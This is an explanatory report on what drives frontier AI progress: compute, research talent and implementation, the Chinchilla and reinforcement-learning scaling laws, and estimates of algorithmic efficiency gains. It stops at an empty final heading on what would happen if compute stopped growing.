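# Compute, research talent and implementation: the three inputs to frontier AI progress and what limits each

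## The three inputs and how they fit together

Frontier AI models are the systems at or near the highest general capability at the time of their release. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most explanations of why each generation outperforms the last are based on three inputs: compute, research talent and implementation. Compute is the processing that AI chips do. Engineers measure the compute used for one job in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers, and often measure a data centre's capacity in megawatts or gigawatts. Research talent means people able to propose, choose and judge research ideas at the frontier. Implementation is the engineering that turns those ideas into code, data, infrastructure and completed runs.

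Laboratories use compute for three jobs. Training compute goes into the final runs that produce a released model. Experiment compute goes into trial runs that test ideas but don't produce a model for release. Inference compute goes into running finished models, whether for customers or for the laboratory's own agents (AI systems that work through a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what breaks). Chip time used for one job is unavailable for the others.

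One measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines a model's scores on 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, giving more credit for success on harder tests. An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

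### What goes into a model, and what goes into progress

Compute, research talent and implementation are the inputs to AI progress, meaning the gap between this year's best model and last year's. People often confuse them with the inputs to a model, which are compute, data and algorithms.

The list of inputs for models goes back at least to 2018, when OpenAI's post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually cited as "AI and Compute", attributed AI progress to algorithmic innovation, data and the compute available for training. Data already included interactive environments as well as the examples used in supervised learning. OpenAI measured only compute, since it considered the other two hard to track, and reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues,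 2022) names the same three inputs but reports a slower doubling time of about six months, from a sample roughly ten times as large, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models since 2020.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured algorithmic progress by tracking the compute needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. By 2019, that compute had fallen by a factor of 44. This approach expresses algorithmic progress as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

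None of this explains where better algorithms come from. Someone proposes a change, engineers code it, and a trial run shows whether it helps. Better algorithms are therefore a product of the inputs on the list for progress, and anyone who adds the two lists together counts the same gain twice. Suppose that in one year training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. An analyst who then adds a further gain for brilliant researchers and fast engineers is double counting, because their work produced the threefold gain in efficiency.

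The algorithmic share of progress also depends on compute for experiments, not only on people, and published figures rarely show how much was used. For example, OpenAI's 2018 post put the training of the first transformer, the network design behind today's language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second). It put a neural translation system at 79, about 900 times as much. The transformer changed the field despite its smaller training run, but each figure covers the training of a single model and leaves out the trials before it, so the transformer's figure is poor evidence of how much compute the discovery took.

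### One improvement from idea to release

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the most detailed public map of the work in between. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, and three Epoch researchers tried to do the same for frontier AI research. They listed more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. This first attempt draws on earlier literature and brainstorming. The taxonomy does not sort the phases by input, but most of them match an input fairly plainly. A hypothetical change to the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, illustrates this. The change might let the model process long documents with less compute.

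First, somebody has to choose this idea over the many others competing for people and chips. That takes hardly any compute. It takes research talent, particularly research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. Researchers then design the experiment by specifying what changes in the network, how large the trial model should be, and what result would count as a success. This also takes mostly research talent, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which adopts the taxonomy, describes the design phase as covering engineering specifications as well as research ideas.

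Then engineers build the code and the datasets. This is the clearest case of implementation, though it also uses inference compute when agents write the code. When the trial runs, experiment compute becomes the main input. Engineers are still needed because clusters fail and runs go wrong. Epoch divides this phase into monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service that delivers models to users reliable. Researchers next analyse whether the gain is real or due to chance in one run, and whether it would hold in a model a hundred times larger. This takes mostly research talent, with some engineering for the tests. Last, they communicate the finding to whoever controls the next allocation, which takes mainly staff time.

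An idea usually has to go through the loop more than once. If it succeeds in a small trial, it returns to the start, where someone decides whether to test it at a larger scale. After more rounds, the change can join others in a core training run. This is the "run" phase again, but it now uses training compute, and after release the model uses inference compute. According to OpenAI, a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

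Compute is thus used mostly in one phase, research talent mainly at the start and end, and implementation in between. If writing code takes less work, experiments will be ready to run sooner, but the queue for chips will move no faster. Epoch's team considered organising the list by stage of training instead, separating pre-training, in which a model learns from a large stock of data, from post-training, which adjusts it afterwards. They dropped the idea partly because a task like writing experiment code would appear in every stage. They also concede that future AI systems may make progress in ways very different from present research, in which case a list of human tasks would not cover the work behind that progress.

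### Other divisions, and the place of data

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work differently, into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding what to run, interpreting results, choosing what to try next). These correspond closely to implementation and research talent. Compute is outside the division but is still needed, since in Anthropic's view execution now takes almost no human time but still requires chips.

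The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses experiment compute, coding labour and research taste as inputs. In the model, automated coding lets a project implement experiments faster, and better taste increases what it learns from each one. Coding labour and research taste are narrower than what this report calls implementation and research talent. Implementation also includes keeping a cluster working through a long run, and research talent also includes the supply of people who can do the work.

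Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use only two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for experiments. This simplification suits their purpose, since they simulate a world in which AI has already automated the research. It is less useful for the present, when writing code may become easier while good judgement stays as scarce as before, because a single labour term would average the two and hide the difference.

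Data is the obvious gap in the three-input scheme. Models learn from it, and OpenAI treated it as an equal input in 2018. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat data as a separate input to capability and warn that a lack of high-quality data could limit capability. Davidson and Houlden count data as part of software. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. One of the model's developers is uneasy about this assumption and guesses that modelling data would lengthen the forecast timeline a little, at least if synthetic data (material generated by AI) proves hard to rely on fully.

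Data can reasonably be counted as part of implementation, since assembling a dataset or building a practice environment is engineering, and Epoch's "build" phase covers datasets alongside code. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress acts like an increase in data, which would make a data shortage less likely to limit progress. But this classification fails for data that engineers can't produce on demand, most clearly existing human writing. Larger training runs could use more and more of it, and adding engineers would not increase the supply. A real weakness of the three-input scheme is that, if that supply became the limit, the shortage would look like an unexplained slowdown in algorithms.

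### Two relations

Two relations tie the lists together. The first gives the capability of a model:

$$Y = F(A \times T)$$

Here *Y* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Capability depends on the product of *A* and *T*, called effective compute, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The function *F* relates effective compute to capability, and its shape comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas. Multiplying *A* by *T* assumes that an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every model size. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would allow for gains that depend on scale.

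The second relation gives the growth of efficiency:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} \, G(E, R, M)^{\lambda}$$

*E* is experiment compute, *R* is research talent and *M* is implementation; *G* combines them into one quantity of research input. Efficiency grows faster with more research input, and its growth rate also depends on how much efficiency people have already gained. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find, so the same research input yields a smaller percentage gain each year. The exponent *λ* sets the return to doing more research at one time. If it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, as we would expect if teams duplicate each other's work.

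Both relations adapt a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes this measure. In the main version of the model, the three researchers use experiment compute alone in place of *G*, partly for simplicity and partly because they find it plausible that compute, rather than labour, is the main bottleneck. An appendix adds a single term for human researchers, *L*, giving *E*<sup>1−α</sup>*L*<sup>α</sup>. Here *R* and *M* replace *L* to keep judgement and engineering separate.

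Under the second relation, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of research input. If *λ* and *β* are equal, every doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of research input. If research input stays constant, efficiency still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year. Steady progress in algorithms therefore suggests that someone has been steadily adding chips, people or engineering.

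The relations also differ in timing. Doubling training compute gives the next model an immediate, one-time improvement, whereas doubling research input makes efficiency rise faster for a while, and the discoveries carry over to later models.

Both formulas omit a feedback loop. AI agents now do part of the implementation, so capability and inference compute feed back into *M*, and perhaps eventually into *R*. Cunningham and colleagues build their model around this loop, in which better algorithms lead to better AI, which in turn leads to better algorithms.

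### Which input binds

Frontier AI progress needs chips, researchers and working code, and would stop if any one of them were missing. An input can therefore be essential without being the binding constraint, which is the input that would speed progress most if it alone were doubled.

Elasticity, a measure from economics, fits the test closely. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity is constant, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. In the version with one labour term, if *λ* is 1 and *α* is 0.4 (values chosen purely for illustration), doubling experiment compute raises the pace of algorithmic progress by 52 per cent and doubling labour raises it by 32 per cent, so compute is the binding input. In the compute-only version, doubling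 labour would not change the pace.

The test has limits. It does not account for price, and a laboratory may do better by buying more of a cheaper input, even one that constrains progress less. The result also depends on the period, because the inputs take effect at different speeds. Extra training compute helps more over a few months, but extra research may overtake it later. The answer can also change as soon as a laboratory acts on it. The formula with fixed exponents rules this out, since its ranking stays the same however unbalanced the inputs become. That is implausible in an extreme case, such as a laboratory with ten thousand engineers and one chip. If the inputs are hard to substitute for one another, whichever falls behind becomes the constraint.

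The developers themselves expect this shifting pattern. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In the AI Futures Project's model, further gains in automated coding speed up progress less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. Anthropic says the bottleneck could become human review, if people cannot check code as fast as its Claude models write it, or the supply of chips and electricity. More chips would not obviously relieve the first, which is a shortage of people's attention.

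## What scaling laws say compute will buy

Researchers derive the scaling laws that give *F*, the link from effective compute to capability, by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to a larger compute budget to forecast the performance of much larger models. Developers rely on these forecasts because they can usually afford to train a model only once at the largest sizes.

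### From small models to a curve

Most scaling laws predict a model's loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and better models have lower losses. If a plot of loss against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, the relation is a power law, and each doubling of compute lowers the loss by the same percentage.

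For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so doubling compute lowered loss by about 3.4 per cent and increasing it tenfold by about 11 per cent. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference.

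The same curves suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The largest models of the next two years fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected the earlier advice on how to split compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes within each, giving smaller models more text so that total compute stayed the same. The smallest models did badly because they lacked capacity and the largest because they saw too little text, so the best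 size lay in between. The researchers then fitted a line through the nine best sizes to forecast the best size for larger budgets. All three methods implied that size and data should grow at about the same rate, each by roughly 3.2 times when the budget grows tenfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the earlier error partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and the final loss is lowest when the decline lasts about as long as the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw the trend bend slightly at larger sizes.

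The correction passed a test at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. That was about 190 times the largest of the nine compute budgets in their earlier experiments. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. This is good evidence for the new split, although Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and the comparison includes only two large runs.

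### What ten times the compute does to loss

One of the three methods produced the formula that people now usually mean by "the Chinchilla scaling law":

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad C \approx 6ND$$

*L* is the final loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the training compute in FLOP. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited training. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants that come from the fit. (*E* and *A* have nothing to do here with experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency.)

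The 6 in the compute rule is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Chinchilla, 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens gives about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

A fixed budget fixes the product of *N* and *D*, so a larger model means less text. The best split is the point where a small shift towards size would gain exactly as much as it lost, which happens when *aA*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> equals *bB*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>. If a developer keeps to that split as the budget grows, *N* rises in proportion to *C*<sup>*b*/(*a*+*b*)</sup> and both extra terms shrink at the same rate:

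$$L - E \propto C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

The left-hand side is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. How fast it falls depends on *a* and *b*, and two sets of values for them have been published. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula. Their constants differed significantly from the original ones because the original fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The 2022 paper had also rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to distort its predictions.

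| | Original fit (2022), unrounded | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *a* | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *b* | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent *ab*/(*a*+*b*) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from tenfold compute | 30.0% | 33.7% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | about 88 times | about 49 times |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The last three rows are calculated from the constants. The refit is the better choice because it fits the recovered data more closely and removes a contradiction. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

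The cut of a third applies only to the reducible loss, which is small. On the refit, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16, on top of an *E* of 1.82, so ten times the compute would lower its total loss from about 1.97 to 1.92, less than 3 per cent. The original constants give a higher estimate of the reducible loss, about 0.23.

Developers now deliberately depart from the best split between model size and training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. Under the refit constants, such a model has about a tenth more reducible loss than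 the best split would give for the same training compute, but it is less than a third of the size. That is probably a good trade for a company with many users. Because the split now varies, loss can no longer be predicted from training compute alone, even with a perfect scaling law.

The method has weaknesses that matter more as the extrapolation gets longer. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the fixed-budget method, whose users include Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that parts of the procedure for fitting the formula are entirely heuristic. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), there is also no settled theory of why loss should follow a power law. People trust the curve because it has held so far, which is a weaker basis for extrapolation than an explanation would be.

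### From loss to ability

Loss doesn't directly measure what makes a model useful to customers. It is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict or unimportant, so the one step that decides whether a proof works barely affects it. Its absolute value also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, so losses from two laboratories may not be comparable.

Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Chinchilla's loss on a test set of Wikipedia articles was only about 4 per cent below Gopher's, but it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. The gain was uneven, with Chinchilla doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. The relation between loss and ability is even less direct for long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and a model must get every one right, a model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time will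 finish about 37 per cent of attempts, while one that succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time will finish about 61 per cent.

Analysts can relate compute directly to test scores, without using loss. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues regressed models' ECI scores on the natural logarithm of their training compute and found a slope of about 6.5. Doubling compute is therefore associated with about 4.5 more points, and a tenfold increase with about 15 (6.5 × 2.303), which is three quarters of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

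The slope is useful for rough estimates but less reliable than it looks. Developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, so the regression is weakest for the models that matter most now. Larger training runs also tend to be more recent and to use better algorithms. Unless the regression separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms, it overstates the effect of compute.

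Better algorithms and extra chips count the same way toward effective compute, so Cunningham and colleagues also apply the slope to algorithmic efficiency when they estimate whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. But they cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been faster at frontier scale than at small scale. If so, the slope may be about right for compute but wrong for algorithms.

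### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla formula covers only pre-training. Frontier models now also go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems many times, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The stage started small. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for it, or 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They also report that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.)

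Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for a law that would do for RL what Chinchilla's did for pre-training. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. A power law fitted these results less reliably than an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

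*R*(*C*) is the share of problems solved after RL compute *C*, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling that the curve approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *k* is 1, a value chosen for illustration, the model makes 91 per cent of the possible gain at ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub> and 99 per cent at a hundred times, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only about 8 percentage points.

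In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted its path to 100,000. This was a success for a field that had mostly relied on trial and error, but the team extrapolated only by a factor of two, while Hoffmann and colleagues went beyond their nine budgets by a factor of about 190.

The ceiling depended on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. Other choices, including how to order the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more, so a laboratory that picks its method from short trials without fitting a curve may pick the wrong one. A larger model, Llama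 4 Scout, outperformed the small one while using a sixth of the RL compute. Pre-training and RL therefore work together, and a formula for either stage alone will miss part of the gain from compute.

That joint formula did not exist when Khatri and colleagues wrote, and they left it to future work. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics, with a smaller test on code, and their test problems closely resembled the training problems. Later studies address narrower parts of the problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), for example, examines how to divide the compute that generates a model's attempts. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that scaling laws for RL remained largely unpublished. Laboratories may have better ones internally, but outside forecasters can't use them.

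### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at 5.2 months, or fivefold growth a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Between 2020 and the November 2026 update of Epoch's trends page, compute grew about 10,000-fold through a combination of more chips, longer runs and better processors.

GPT-5 is an exception to the long-run trend. Edelman, Denain and colleagues concluded in September 2025, in an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that it used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. They attributed this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training, which includes RL, on a smaller model. A developer can multiply RL compute several times over without a record-breaking run, but only while RL is a small share of the budget. Starting from R1-Zero's 3.75 per cent, a 27-fold increase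 makes RL use as much compute as pre-training, and another tenfold increase then multiplies total training compute by 5.5. The same analysts expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs.

The growth rate also allows a check on the ECI slope. If compute grows fivefold each year and the slope is 6.5, compute alone should add about 10.5 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That would leave only 3.5 points a year for better algorithms, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year, compared with a standard estimate of three times. Models without reasoning gained just 6 points a year, less than the 10.5 expected from compute alone.

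These numbers don't fit together well. Either the slope is too steep, perhaps because it includes some algorithmic progress, or the compute behind the leading models has recently grown more slowly than the long-run trend, or both. GPT-5 is a reason to suspect slower compute growth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 on the ECI, 16 points above GPT-5. That lead corresponds to about twelve times as much effective compute, but it is impossible to tell from the score how much of that came from chips.

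### Are returns to scale falling?

In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord makes the best-known case that the 2020 scaling graphs show poor returns. He accepts that scaling has worked, and a summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) describes it as a huge success, but his concern is how much compute it takes. A power law is a straight line only on logarithmic axes, where each step to the right multiplies the amount of compute. On ordinary axes, the same curve flattens quickly.

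In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Ord said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That number comes from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, since 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> is 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. But their formula has no *E*, so it treats all of the loss as removable. On the Chinchilla formula, halving the part that compute can remove takes 88 times as much compute, or 49 times on the refit. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is less than three years of scaling, compared with more than eight for a factor of a million. Ord is right that returns diminish, but his figure makes them look far worse than the Chinchilla formula does.

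Ord's argument about RL is harder to answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he uses OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models to report that 100 times as much RL compute raised o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 per cent. Across o1 and o3 together, a 10,000-fold increase raised scores from about 26 to 88 per cent. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that RL compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute, which lets a model think for longer. He concludes that RL scale-ups will soon be impractical, and that most further gains from this approach will raise the cost of every answer.

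This estimate depends on the methods OpenAI was using at the time and on scores from one competition. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that the rate can change, since better training methods raised the ceiling and a larger model needed much less RL. The results also support part of Ord's case, because every fitted curve levels off. Ord also said that growth in pre-training compute had stalled. That was a fair reading in October 2025, just after GPT-5's release, but Epoch AI's later figures for total training compute don't show a lasting stall.

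The main reply is that capability hasn't flattened in the way the loss curves might suggest. Cunningham and colleagues describe ECI as rising almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute has brought roughly the same number of points, with no clear sign that the next will bring fewer. Ord could accept this, since a constant gain each time cost is multiplied is still a falling gain per dollar. The remaining dispute is over how much each additional point is worth.

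The next improvement from added compute might be worth more than the last one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a small improvement could unlock a valuable or risky capability. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem, which no number of $100 queries could do. The writer isn't sure that such thresholds exist, and neither source offers a measurement. CSET also gives an example that counts against relying on compute. A trend on one test implied a pass rate of only about 80 per cent for a billion-dollar model and 90 per cent for a trillion-dollar one, but people had already beaten both figures by finding better ways to use existing models.

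The value of a point matters because developers have to keep paying for larger increases in compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so a run with ten times the compute costs about six times as much as the run before it. A company can sustain this spending as long as investors or customers believe the next 15 points are worth six times the price of the last 15. If they stop believing that and compute only doubles each year, the slope implies compute will add about 4.5 points a year instead of 10.5.

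## How better methods stretch the same compute

A laboratory that can't afford ten times the compute can look for methods that need a tenth as much. Outsiders have to infer the resulting gain in algorithmic efficiency. They estimate how much compute each model used and how capable it is, then attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods.

### Measuring what compute leaves unexplained

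The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to fix a level of capability and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. This requires many models of about equal capability, and few exist. Anson Ho gives an example of the problem in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. Ho treats such cases as obvious outliers, but they make him trust the approach less.

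The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time, and to count improvement over time at a given amount of compute as better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted such a model to image classification results. It divided the progress among compute, data and algorithms using Shapley values, which credit each factor with its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Algorithms contributed roughly as much as compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to more than 200 language models.

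Ho concedes that a model he used assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Progress that seems to come from better methods can also come from compute that was left out of the count. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. An analyst who counts only the small model's training will record an efficiency gain of more than thirty times, but will miss the compute used to train the larger model.

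### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on the scale behind the ECI and estimated efficiency from their scores. Whitfill and colleagues instead compared training compute with time horizon. The ranges below come from Ho's survey.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it counts |
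|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Pre-training only |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | About 3.5 times (2 to 40) | Whatever raises time horizon, but mostly pre-training |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (2 to 50); 10 and 20 by other methods | Whatever raises benchmark scores, but mostly pre-training |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training |

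Cunningham and colleagues describe the Whitfill estimate as covering the whole process, while Ho classes it as mostly pre-training. Both have some basis, because time horizon reflects everything a developer does to a model, but laboratories have published too little about post-training compute for anyone to account for that stage properly.

Ho's tenfold figure is a judgement he made after reviewing the other studies and allowing for post-training, and he jokes about how easily it could change. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models were worth about ten times the compute on certain tests, which gives some support for a figure above three. But that was a single jump and doesn't establish a yearly rate.

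A tenfold yearly gain would also imply that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho himself finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs don't look different enough.

### A few changes that pay off at scale

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct that total from the individual changes behind it.

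The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see what it contributes. Using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the operation applied to each unit's output) by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5 per cent.

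These gains also overlapped. Based on their separate results, four post-2017 changes should together have cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. At this scale, even moving from an LSTM, the standard network for language before the transformer, to a modern transformer cut compute by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

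The team then tested whether the changes were worth more at larger scales. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each type. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one with older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers' curves are nearly parallel, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's curve is flatter. To match an older-style transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*<sup>0.089/0.067</sup>, so the transformer's advantage grows as

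$$C^{\,0.089/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{\,0.33}$$

and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The team put it at about 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017.

The other scale-dependent change was the corrected split between model size and training data. The team calculated its effect without training any models, by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was true and working out the loss a developer would reach by following Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice. The two splits perform about equally well near 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, but at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP the older one needs 3.7 times as much compute. This factor is uncertain because the calculation uses the rounded constants from the 2022 paper.

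The reconstructed gain, extrapolated to 2023, was a factor of 3,360. Transformers trained on the older advice contributed a factor of 352, the corrected split 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. The reconstructed gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the gap might come from data, many small changes, or error in either number.

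The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The LSTM runs stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the budget to which the team extrapolated the curve. Narrowing the gap between the exponents by a quarter lowers the total to 485, and widening it by a quarter raises the total to almost 36,000. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in all these variations, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

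Scale may matter even more than the team estimated. They assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites later studies that put the gain at 7 times and 20 times for large runs and show it growing with compute.

### If compute stopped growing

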